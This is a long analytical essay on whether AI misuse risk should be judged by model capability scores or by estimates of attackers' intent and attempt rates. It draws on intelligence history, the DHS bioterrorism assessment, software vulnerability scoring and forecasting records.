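The answer can depend on how advanced an AI developer's models are. Suppose attackers will attempt either one attack a year or 100, with equal probability, and that stronger safeguards would remove all the harm a model adds.

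In the first case, a weak model either gives attackers no help or adds $10 million of expected harm per attempt, again with equal probability. The safeguards cost $4 million a year and are clearly worthwhile on current evidence. They would still be worthwhile if the developer learned that there was only one attempt a year, since the expected harm would be $5 million. Learning the number of attempts is therefore worth nothing to this decision, despite the 100-fold uncertainty about it. A capability test is worth $2 million a year on average, because it has a 50% chance of saving the $4 million by showing that the safeguards are unnecessary.

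Suppose a stronger model certainly helps attackers and adds either $5 million or $10 million of expected harm per attempt, while suitable safeguards cost $50 million a year. With an average of about 50 attempts a year, the safeguards are worthwhile whichever figure is right, so a further capability test wouldn't change the decision and is worth nothing. But if there is only one attempt a year, the model adds $7.5 million of expected harm, and the safeguards cost $42.5 million more than the harm they prevent. There is a 50% chance of this, so finding out the number of attempts is worth half of that excess, or about $21 million a year.

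Both cases are deliberately simple, but the change between them is realistic. Capability tests are most valuable while they might still show that a model gives attackers no serious help. Anthropic was finding this difficult to show by early 2026, and that September OpenAI announced that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Once a developer knows that a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, its main decision is how much protection to pay for, which depends more on attackers and defences than on the model's exact capabilities.

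Righetti expects uncertainty about attempt rates to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the other parameters, though governments with private information may be able to do more. A developer should therefore compare what each study would cost with how much it could improve the decision. Even crude evidence about attempts can be worth its cost. In the last example, the developer only needs to know whether there is about one attempt a year or about 100, and records of past attempts might be enough to show which.

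Developers could also learn more from the money they spend on measuring capability by testing people with different levels of training. Righetti assumed that AI would double PhDs' laboratory success, and PhDs account for most of the baseline risk. Neither a trial that recruits only novices nor more benchmarks would test that assumption.

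## The same problem in military intelligence, terrorism risk and software security

For decades, intelligence agencies, counterterrorism officials and software companies have faced adversaries whose abilities are easier to count than their plans, as AI developers do now. Their records show what they counted, what they neglected and sometimes what harm the neglect did them.

### Reading intentions from weapons

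*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, compares how leaders and intelligence organisations judged an adversary's long-term intentions. It covers British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

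The intelligence organisations mostly counted weapons, and they also used those counts to judge what the adversary intended. In a joint estimate in 1978, for example, the American agencies expected the Soviet Union to stay assertive for as long as its leaders saw their own strength growing and the West's declining. The agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions, but those that rated Soviet forces as weaker also thought Soviet aims were more moderate.

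Britain's Chiefs of Staff, the heads of its armed forces, reasoned in a similar way. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin, also judging by German readiness, expected war in the autumn of 1939. It began that September. Weapons counts could therefore lead to the right answer, but these two estimates, made in the same year, differed by more than two years.

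Political leaders relied on other evidence. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent the president a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, with no mention of military capabilities. Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union largely because of its withdrawal from Afghanistan, its domestic reforms and his own meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. He and his secretary of state had revised their view of Soviet intentions by mid-1988, about a year before the intelligence agencies did.

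Yarhi-Milo attributes the difference to how intelligence organisations work. They put most of their resources into military inventories, which they can track over time, and so become expert in them. Because nobody has a straightforward way to predict intentions, they use the expertise they have. This is an institutional form of the streetlight effect. Leaders did not rely on weapons in the same way, which counts against the rival explanation that weapons are the best guide to intentions.

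The study doesn't assess whose readings were more accurate, and the leaders' methods could go badly wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain described him as a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". The British evidence is weaker than the American evidence because political intelligence was officially the Foreign Office's job, not the Chiefs of Staff's.

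The agencies' reasoning was also partly circular. They inferred Soviet intentions from estimates of Soviet forces that already depended partly on assumptions about those intentions. In the 1980s they overestimated Soviet strategic forces, which contributed to their overstating Soviet hostility, something they hadn't measured.

A military build-up is still some evidence of hostile intent. How much depends on how often a state with peaceful aims would build up too. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is expansionist. An expansionist state would build up its forces with probability 90%, and a merely frightened one with probability 60%. By Bayes' rule, seeing a build-up should raise the 30% to:

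(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

A very precise count of the missiles wouldn't make this much higher, because the uncertainty is about why the rival built them.

A benchmark score is even weaker evidence of intent than a missile count, because the Soviet government chose to build its missiles, while an AI model's developer, rather than the criminals who might use it, chose to make it good at hacking. The experts in SaferAI's study used the hacking tasks an AI system could solve to estimate how many criminals would join in. They were inferring that easier attacks attract more attackers, which is plausible, but the score provides no evidence for it.

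### Israel in 1973

A fixed belief about intent can do as much damage. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had long-range aircraft and missiles that could threaten Israel's air bases and cities, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This view became known as "the Concept".

By early October, Egypt and Syria had massed forces on Israel's borders. Israeli analysts saw the forces but explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise. On 5 October the analysts still considered war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, put much of the blame on the analysts for holding on to the Concept.

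The Concept was partly an inference from capability, since its main premise was that Egypt lacked the right aircraft. The case is therefore not simply the reverse of Yarhi-Milo's, with a belief about intent overriding good evidence of capability. The analysts misjudged what Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted. Egypt already had the weapons for the limited war he planned, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land under the cover of air-defence missiles and so force a political settlement.

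An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing for the wrong ability. A gang that wants modest ransoms from badly protected companies doesn't need a model that meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which concerns well-protected systems. The developer has to know what attackers want before deciding which capabilities to test.

The Concept had also seemed to pass a test in the spring of 1973, when military intelligence called war unlikely, other Israeli leaders took precautions, and no attack came. This strengthened the analysts' standing, although it was weak evidence for the Concept because Egypt might have been planning to attack later. An AI analyst who has correctly predicted several quiet years could gain the same undeserved confidence. An old military maxim holds that intentions can change faster than capabilities, which is a reason to use a wide range for the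 attempt rate even after a reassuring record.

Historians remember 1973 because the analysts were wrong, and one famous failure can't show how often such beliefs mislead. The case is best read as proof that adding intent to an assessment doesn't always improve it.

### The US bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that assigned probabilities to attackers' choices. It ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the deaths that terrorists might cause with them. The National Research Council of the US National Academies reviewed the assessment at DHS's request. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), began a long dispute about whether analysts can treat a terrorist's decision as a probability.

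DHS used an event tree, a diagram in which each event branches into several possible outcomes, each with its own probability. According to the National Research Council, the tree had 17 stages, from how often terrorists would attempt an attack, through the choice of target and agent, to production, transport and detection. Each complete path through the tree was a scenario. For each scenario, the model multiplied the probabilities along the path by the expected number of deaths. It then added up the scenarios for each agent.

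If terrorists used a given agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. At 20,000 deaths, such a scenario adds only two millionths of a death to the expected total. But the largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios, so the analysts needed the computer to find out whether they added up to a large number of deaths.

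Experts supplied the probabilities in the DHS model, including those for what terrorists would choose to do. By modeling intent, DHS went further than most AI developers do in their published frameworks today, although it treated intent as a fixed number.

DHS had borrowed its method from the study of nuclear reactor accidents. The National Research Council objected that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, watch their opponents and adjust. For an intelligent adversary, its review argued, the probability of each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". If scientists found that an agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, DHS's model would predict more deaths from an attack, but the probability that terrorists would pick that agent would stay the same until someone asked the experts again. A new AI model that made the agent easier to produce would raise the same problem.

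The review also found that DHS had added detail where it had modeling methods, even without the evidence to support it. DHS's model of how diseases spread needed clinical and epidemiological data that didn't exist for any pathogen on the list. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the reviewing committee, wrote in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that this created an illusion of precision. This is a form of the streetlight effect in which analysts work on the part they know how to model.

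DHS also divided all its results by an undisclosed constant so that the 28 agents' average risks added up to one. If better detectors cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published figures would change. Readers could therefore use the ranking to see which agent was worst, but not whether any of them was worth spending money to defend against.

The model also included repeated attacks. If each further attack evades the authorities with probability λ, the expected number of attacks, including the first success, is 1 ÷ (1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 90%. The National Research Council calculated that the formula DHS had used would give 1.25 and the replacement DHS's contractor proposed would give 91.

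The committee unanimously recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

### The department's defence

DHS (2008) accepted many of the recommendations and had already built some of them into its next assessment, but it rejected the conclusion. It said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real and that this error did not affect the results.

DHS's main argument was that the probabilities already allowed for an intelligent adversary, because the intelligence analysts who supplied them had first discussed terrorists' aims and decisions. DHS recalled that a member of the National Research Council's committee had agreed at a meeting that probabilities could account for this. The Council nevertheless described them as independent of an attack's consequences, which DHS called incorrect.

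DHS also criticised the committee's proposed alternatives, which were models in which terrorists choose whatever does the most harm. DHS argued that terrorists wouldn't know what that was, since even the US government, with its sophisticated models, couldn't always predict it. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, and nobody had any. This is a good objection, because a model that assumes a perfectly informed attacker produces a worst case rather than a forecast, even if the result is called an output.

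DHS also pointed to a simpler analysis it had run in parallel, which confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. This agreement is less persuasive. It is weak evidence that either analysis can predict what attackers will do, because DHS carried out both and bioterrorist attacks have been too rare to check either ranking against events.

Some of the criticism was weak too. Parnell and colleagues argued that if experts had applied the method before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant. But every detailed scenario has a low probability. If terrorists are certain to attack one of 1,000 equally attractive targets, each has a 0.1% probability of being attacked, and these probabilities still add up to 100%. The risk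 would look too small if the scenarios were never added up, but DHS added them up for each agent. The criticism that still stands is that the probabilities didn't change in response to what defenders did.

### When attackers choose last

Barry Ezell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), made the academic case for the method. They defended this formula as a useful first indicator:

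risk = probability of attack × probability of success, given an attack × consequence of success

They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, so a terrorist attack is not fundamentally different from a flood in that respect. The analyst can revise the probabilities as intelligence comes in.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on their own information, not the analyst's. Neither side was neutral. Gerald Brown had sat on the reviewing committee. Ezell had co-written a technical note for the department's reply, and one of his co-authors had managed the DHS assessment. But readers can check Brown and Cox's argument because it rests on worked examples.

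In one of these, terrorists have the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000.

If the attackers know only these odds, they will choose B. But if they can first find out for certain whether B would work, there is a 60% chance they learn that it would and attack B. Otherwise they switch to A, which succeeds 30% of the time, so the chance of a successful attack on A is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. The table gives the expected deaths under these assumptions.

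| Defence | Attackers can't investigate B | Attackers can investigate B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting B is best in the first case and protecting both is best in the second. The defender has the same correct estimates of how likely each attack is to work in both cases, but does not know what the attackers can find out before they choose.

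If the defender can't tell which case applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. That option is light protection for both, which results in at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 180,000 for protecting B. An analyst who prefers probabilities could instead estimate the chance, q, that the attackers can investigate. Protecting B then results in 60,000 + 120,000q expected deaths, and protecting both results in 120,000 + 24,000q. Protecting B is better if q is below 62.5%.

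The example shows that a single fixed probability of attack is misleading when the attackers' choice depends on the defence or on information they can still gather, not that probabilities are useless against terrorists. Brown and Cox accept that analysts could model this dependence, but object that the usual method leaves it out. Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can always express uncertainty as a probability, but the analyst has to assign that probability to the right event.

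Publishing an estimate can change what attackers do. They might avoid the plans that experts rank as most likely, which would make the ranking wrong, or copy the plan that experts consider most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking right even if the experts' reasons were poor. Similarly, an AI developer that announces which models are dangerously good at hacking might show criminals which ones to try. Better information can also discourage attackers. In the example, if they could investigate both A and B, there would be a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) that they would find neither workable and not attack.

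#### Misleading records of past attacks

The obvious remedy is to study what attackers have actually done. Brown and Cox give an invented example in which this fails as well.

| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% of 1,100 | 11% of 1,011 |
| Elite | 50% of 1,000 | 91% of 11 |
| Ordinary | 5% of 100 | 10% of 1,000 |

Both kinds of attacker succeed about twice as often with B as with A. Attack A looks more successful in the top row only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only that row would conclude that A is the greater weakness and strengthen the defences against it. If this pushes attackers towards B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles.

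Brown and Cox later cited this example to argue that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge could be "worse than useless" when terrorists know things that the analysts don't. That goes too far, because the example is contrived. There is no explanation of why elite attackers who knew that B worked better chose A 1,000 times out of 1,011, and an analyst who asked would have found the missing information. But the statistical problem is real, and it could easily arise with AI misuse, because the people who misuse AI range from novices to professional criminals. A count of incidents is much more informative if it records who was behind them.

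### Bioweapons and the skills nobody counted

Another criticism of bioweapons assessments is that they misjudge capability itself. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argue that analysts counted what they could list: pathogens, equipment, published methods and trained scientists. In their view, the analysts paid too little attention to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that can't be fully written down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. The analysts also neglected organisation, such as whether managers let scientists cooperate and correct mistakes.

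Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence includes the Soviet weapons programme. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received experienced staff from another site and written procedures for making an anthrax weapon, but it still needed years to produce the weapon. An analyst with only a list of the plant's equipment and documents would have thought it was ready much earlier.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo clearly intended to kill people. In the early 1990s it had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, and it tried to spread both botulinum toxin and anthrax. Nobody is known to have died from either, and its anthrax was a vaccine strain. The barriers to biological weapons protected people from these attacks, but the cult still killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo underground in 1995 with the nerve agent sarin.

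Neglecting such barriers can have large consequences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Much of the evidence came from a single informant, code-named Curveball. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion. Vogel argues that the agencies concentrated on whether the laboratories were technically plausible and gave too little thought to the people and working conditions they would have required. But the agencies also had a poor source and a strong belief about Iraq's intentions, so a better understanding of laboratory work might not have corrected their judgment.

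An AI benchmark of written biology questions measures knowledge that people can put into words, which Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley consider the smaller obstacle. The two uplift studies that CSIS reported fit their view, since AI gave a clear benefit in written protocols but not in the laboratory trial.

The usual reply is that such barriers fall. Companies sell kits and services that replace steps that once took long practice, and today's experts may have forgotten how hard those steps were. AI could speed this up, because a beginner can describe a failed experiment to a model, or show it a photograph, and get the kind of advice that once came from a colleague. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since, so its result may already be out of date.

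The historical cases can't show how quickly the barriers are falling, because none of the people in them had help from AI models. They do suggest that a good test would require participants to do the physical work over months and recover from their own mistakes. Organisational barriers would need separate study, because a model might let one person do work that used to take a team, which would remove the problems of managing a secret team.

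Critics of capability scores often cite this literature, which is about measuring capability rather than about neglecting attackers' intentions. An analyst who applied all its lessons would measure capability much better but might still know nothing about the attempt rate.

### Severity and exploitation in software

Software security is the one field where people have compared a score based on technical properties with what attackers later did. Companies learn of far more flaws in their software than they can fix quickly, so they have to choose which to fix first. For years many have relied on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

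In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the basic score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, or how far an attacker could read data, change it or stop the system from working. The other letters stand for how close the attacker must get (attack vector), how complicated the attack is, what access rights it requires and whether it needs a user to act.

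A serious flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet gets the highest value for every input: 0.56 for each kind of loss, and 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85 for ease of exploitation. These give an impact of about 5.9 and an exploitability of about 3.9, for a score of 9.8. None of the inputs measures whether anyone is likely to attack. Later adjustments can account for published attack code, but the base score that most people see leaves them out, so a flaw that no one ever tries to exploit still scores 9.8.

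FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, warns that the score measures severity, not risk. Companies and regulators have often used it as if it measured risk, because it is public, standardised and available soon after a flaw becomes known. In the payment-card industry, for example, a company normally fails its security scan if the scan finds any flaw with a score of 4.0 or above.

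In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), Jacobs and colleagues found signs of exploitation for only about 6% of all published software flaws. Their paper presents a version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST runs. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its designers trained it on records of exploitation attempts from sensors on real networks. The inputs include the flaw's type and age, the software's maker, whether anyone has published attack code, and the components of the CVSS score.

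FIRST compared the two systems on about 139,000 flaws, using exploitation recorded in October 2023. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them (2.8%) that month.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws included | Share of chosen flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

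Picking flaws at random would have given 2.8% in the last column. The CVSS rule did about 1.4 times as well as chance, and the EPSS rule about 24 times as well. Out of every 1,000 flaws, a company following the CVSS rule would have fixed 574, including 23 that attackers exploited. Following the EPSS rule, it would have fixed 27, including about 17 that attackers exploited.

The EPSS rule did miss more of the exploited flaws, 37% compared with 18% for the CVSS rule, and a company with the staff to fix more than half of all flaws would be safer doing so. A lower EPSS threshold would catch more flaws but take more work. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, since predicting exploitation is the purpose of EPSS but not of CVSS. It is still a fair test for companies that use severity to guess where attackers will strike.

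EPSS also shows that capability evidence can be useful. Published attack code makes a flaw easier to exploit, and the CVSS components describe how hard the attack is. EPSS uses both, but their weights are set from data on past exploitation rather than by argument.

EPSS also favours what can be measured, since it learns only from attacks that sensors can recognise. If a spy agency uses an unknown flaw against three targets, the attacks may not appear in the data. The score gives the probability that someone, somewhere in the world, will try to exploit a flaw. It doesn't estimate the risk to a particular company or the damage an attack would do. In line with Brown and Cox's argument, attackers could in principle turn to flaws with low scores, but FIRST updates the scores every day, which limits how long this would go unnoticed.

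### The closest parallel

The closest parallel to AI capability thresholds is CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Like a benchmark score, a CVSS score describes a technical property that people can assess before any attack. Organisations attach rules to it, such as fixing every flaw above a certain score, much as AI developers promise protections when a model reaches a certain level. In both cases, the people who maintain the measure say that it isn't a measure of risk, but others are tempted to use it as one. Software security is also the only one of these fields in which anyone has measured what is lost by doing so.

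The military cases are less similar. The agencies Yarhi-Milo studied were trying to work out one adversary government's aims from the weapons it had chosen to build. An AI developer built the dangerous tool itself and faces thousands of possible attackers it can't identify.

The lesson from software applies most directly to AI-assisted cybercrime, where attacks are common enough to learn from. It doesn't carry over to engineered epidemics. EPSS could draw on 3,852 exploited flaws in a single month, but no statistical method can learn how to weigh capability evidence from a catastrophe that has never happened. The DHS assessment is the better comparison for such harms, because the department also had a short record and had to rely on experts. The department included a probability for every step but couldn't show that the probabilities described real terrorists.

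## Are estimates based on intent unfalsifiable?

The lack of past engineered epidemics to learn from gives defenders of capability scores a countercharge. They can argue that estimates of intent are worse than biased, because nobody can test them:

1. If no possible observation could count against a claim, the claim gives no information about what will happen.
2. Claims about attackers' intent are like this. If an attack comes, somebody intended it. If none comes, the attackers may be waiting, or may never have wanted to attack.
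3. Risk estimates should therefore rest on capability, which anyone can test.

The premise about information is correct. An observation changes the odds between two claims only if it is more likely under one than under the other. So if every possible observation is equally likely whether or not a claim is true, no evidence can change the claim's probability. But evidence can count against a claim without refuting it. If a forecast gives a 10% chance of an attack in a given year, neither an attack nor a year without one contradicts it, though either shifts the odds between that forecast and one that gives a different probability.

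The premise about intent is true of some claims and false of others.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| This person wants to cause an epidemic | Very little, until the person acts |
| One in 1,000 capable people attempts this attack each year | A count of attempts far from the predicted number |
| There is a 20% chance of such an attack within ten years | The outcome, especially across many such forecasts |
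| Nobody serious would ever try | Nothing, if the speaker decides afterwards who was serious |

### States of mind and attempt rates

Claims about what a particular person or government secretly wants are the most open to the charge of being unfalsifiable. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, writes in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that biological tools have so many legitimate uses that using one shows almost nothing about intent. Paxton adds that a state's interest in biological weapons depends on its larger goals and changes with them. But some claims about intent are more useful than others. Nautilus Institute's *Political and Military Intention Estimation* introduces a 1980 report by Frank Stech, who wanted analysts to distinguish an adversary's intentions from its motivations, goals and capabilities. Unlike a claim that an adversary is generally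 hostile, a claim that it intends to invade this spring leads to a prediction.

An estimate of AI misuse depends on how many people try to misuse AI, and rarely on one person's state of mind. Similarly, a car insurer needs to know how many drivers will crash, but not which ones.

In the invented example from earlier, 10,000 people could carry out an attack. If one in 1,000 of them tries each year, there are about ten attempts a year, and if one in 100,000 tries, there is about one a decade. Suppose the police record only a tenth of attempts, and five years pass without a recorded one. The probability of this is under 1% at the higher rate and about 95% at the lower rate, so the quiet period favours the lower rate by about 140 to 1. An analyst can therefore use incomplete records to test an estimated attempt rate, provided they can roughly estimate what share of attempts is recorded.

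Taken literally, "nobody would try" is the easiest claim in the table to refute, because a single attempt is enough. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts refuted it for biological weapons in the 1990s. The claim becomes untestable when the speaker replies that the cult was a special case. The opposite warning, "someone will try eventually", is untestable as stated, because no number of years without an attempt contradicts it. Untestable claims about intent can therefore raise an estimate as well as lower it.

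### Records of attempts

Researchers at the University of Maryland keep a database of ideologically motivated attempts by non-state groups and individuals to acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. In most of the others, the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them first. These failures are useful evidence about intent because they show that people tried.

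They also show that intent isn't fixed. Binder lists 32 abandoned plots, and in at least 12 of them the plotters went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons. They still wanted to do harm, but by a different method. If they switched because the original weapon was too hard to build, an AI system that made it easier might have led some of them to continue.

The records count against some confident claims. Anyone who predicted in 2000 that such plots would keep becoming more common was wrong. The number has generally fallen since then, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten events. Only 28 of the 284 attacks used a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has used a toxin, a poison that can't spread from person to person.

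Binder's team used only public sources, so the database partly measures how open governments are. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others in the whole period. Righetti gives a more worrying example from the United States, which has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year. But some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it.

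Incomplete records can show that an estimate is too low, because at least the recorded attempts took place. If an estimate looks too high, the analyst can always reply that other attempts went unrecorded. That reply is testable only if the analyst says what share of attempts the records capture and defines an attempt, since a looser definition gives a higher rate. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, an earlier dataset from the same university, included "proto-plots" as well as plots and attacks.

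### The Lugar survey

A forecast with a deadline is easier to check. In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported how likely they thought each of four kinds of attack was to happen anywhere in the world.

| Type of attack | Average, 5 years | Average, 10 years | Median, 10 years |
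|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 19.7% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 20.1% | 30.5% | 15% |
| "Dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 27.1% | 39.8% | 40% |

Lugar put the combined chance of at least one such attack within ten years at up to 70%. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none had happened after almost twice that time. They conclude that the experts predicted poorly.

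The outcome counts against the experts, but less than it might seem. If the chance of an attack within ten years was 70%, the chance of no attack was 30%, whereas a sceptic who put the risk at 5% would have given no attack a 95% chance. A decade without an attack therefore favours the sceptic by about three to one. If the same yearly risks had continued until 2024, the odds would be about nine to one. Booker and colleagues also mistakenly treat the small number of experts who answered 0% as a sign of poor prediction. A forecaster who says 10% and sees no attack has not necessarily made an error. Only the respondents who gave some type of attack a 100% chance within ten years were definitely wrong, including four who did so for a nuclear attack and three for a chemical one.

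Some answers may not have been forecasts. Asked the chance of a dirty bomb within ten years, 21% of respondents chose a figure from 50% to 59%, compared with 6% in the range just below and 1% in the range just above. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts answered exactly 50%, and some of them may have meant that they didn't know.

The experts were also forecasting attacks rather than intent. We can't tell from the quiet decade whether they overestimated how many people would try, overestimated the plotters' skill or underestimated the defences. Binder found that such plotters generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, which suggests that part of the error may have been overestimating capability.

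Vague wording makes a forecast harder to check. The questions about biological and chemical attacks specified "numerous fatalities" without giving a number. Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out several chemical attacks in 2007, and a reader with a low enough threshold might count one of them as major. In December 2008, a US commission made a similar forecast that terrorists were likely to attack somewhere with biological or nuclear weapons within five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. Binder counts five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012, four of them clearly criminal rather than ideological. Whether a toxin attack by terrorists would have proved the commission right depends on what it meant by biological weapons.

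People may not check a forecast even when they can. Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but of the 119 documents Booker and colleagues found that cited it, 105 used or praised its results without rejecting its methods. The appendix, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), includes a Bellona Foundation headline that gave a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act". The 70% covered all four types of attack, and the average for a nuclear attack was 29.2%. The appendix also quotes the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate risk because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. A long record of scored forecasts would be one way to test his claim.

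### Forecasts by intelligence analysts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government intelligence analysts made between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. This is a claim about intent, and someone could check it six months later.

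The analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which rewards forecasters for being confident only when they are right:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0. The analysts scored 0.074, while someone who always gave the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since events they called very likely happened even more often than they had said. Mandel and Barnes showed that moving the forecasts towards 0% or 100% would have cut the typical gap between probability and frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they had used to design it, so it might work less well on new ones. Still, they could find a consistent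 error only because the forecasts were testable.

In their later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The 2,013 forecasts they could code were also accurate and underconfident.

These results don't show that analysts can predict terrorist attacks. Mandel and Barnes didn't score forecasts about intent separately, and about 20% of the numerical forecasts in the 2014 study were too vague to have a clear outcome. The events were also common. Always forecasting their overall frequency would have given a Brier score of 0.240, which implies that they happened about 40% or 60% of the time, so the analysts had many chances to be wrong. By contrast, a forecaster of engineered epidemics could give the same tiny probability every year of a career and get an almost perfect Brier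 score without any skill.

### When the event is too rare to test

Righetti's estimates for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, 0.15% a year without advanced AI help and about 1% with it, show how severe this problem is. If no such epidemic occurs for n years, the evidence favours the lower figure by:

likelihood ratio = (0.9985 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ ≈ 1.0086ⁿ

Ten years without an epidemic would favour the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.09. It would take about 130 such years for the ratio to reach three, the modest level of evidence that the Lugar survey's quiet decade provided. An epidemic would be much more informative, favouring the higher figure by 1 ÷ 0.15, or almost seven to one.

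An estimate of epidemic risk based on a benchmark score would take just as long to check against actual epidemics as one based on intent. In both cases, analysts have to test the quantities that go into the estimate.

Some of these tests are quick. Righetti assumes that AI help would raise laboratory success among science and engineering graduates from 1% to 11%. In a trial with 150 participants using an AI system, one or two would succeed if the system made no difference, and about 16 if it helped as much as Righetti assumes. Such a trial could settle the question in a few months, while observing epidemics might not settle it in a century.

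Righetti's attempt rates are also open to a test, although a rough one. Righetti applies them only to people who could succeed. If they also held for everyone with the training and money, including those who would fail, there would be about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide to make an epidemic virus:

(0.15 × 0.3) + (20 × 0.03) + (200 × 0.01) ≈ 2.6

Each bracket is the number of people in a group, in millions, times the yearly attempts per million. However, Righetti counts only 13 publicly recorded cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year. Perhaps most attempts go unrecorded, or people who would fail seldom try, or the estimated rates are too high. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, but it gives a reason to question an estimate of intent.

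Testing the parts separately can still miss connections between them. Several of Righetti's reviewers pointed out that people who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually capable or determined, and so more likely than average to succeed at the other steps. An analyst who measured the success rate for each step in the general population and multiplied the rates would underestimate the risk.

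### Leaving intent out still assumes a value

Even if intent were completely untestable, that wouldn't justify basing estimates on capability alone. Leaving out the attempt rate means assuming that everyone capable will attack, and that assumption is easy to test. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could already make a dangerous virus and get past the practical obstacles, and that about 20% of attacks would become epidemics. If all 89,000 attacked every year, they would cause almost 18,000 epidemics a year, each killing at least 10,000 people.

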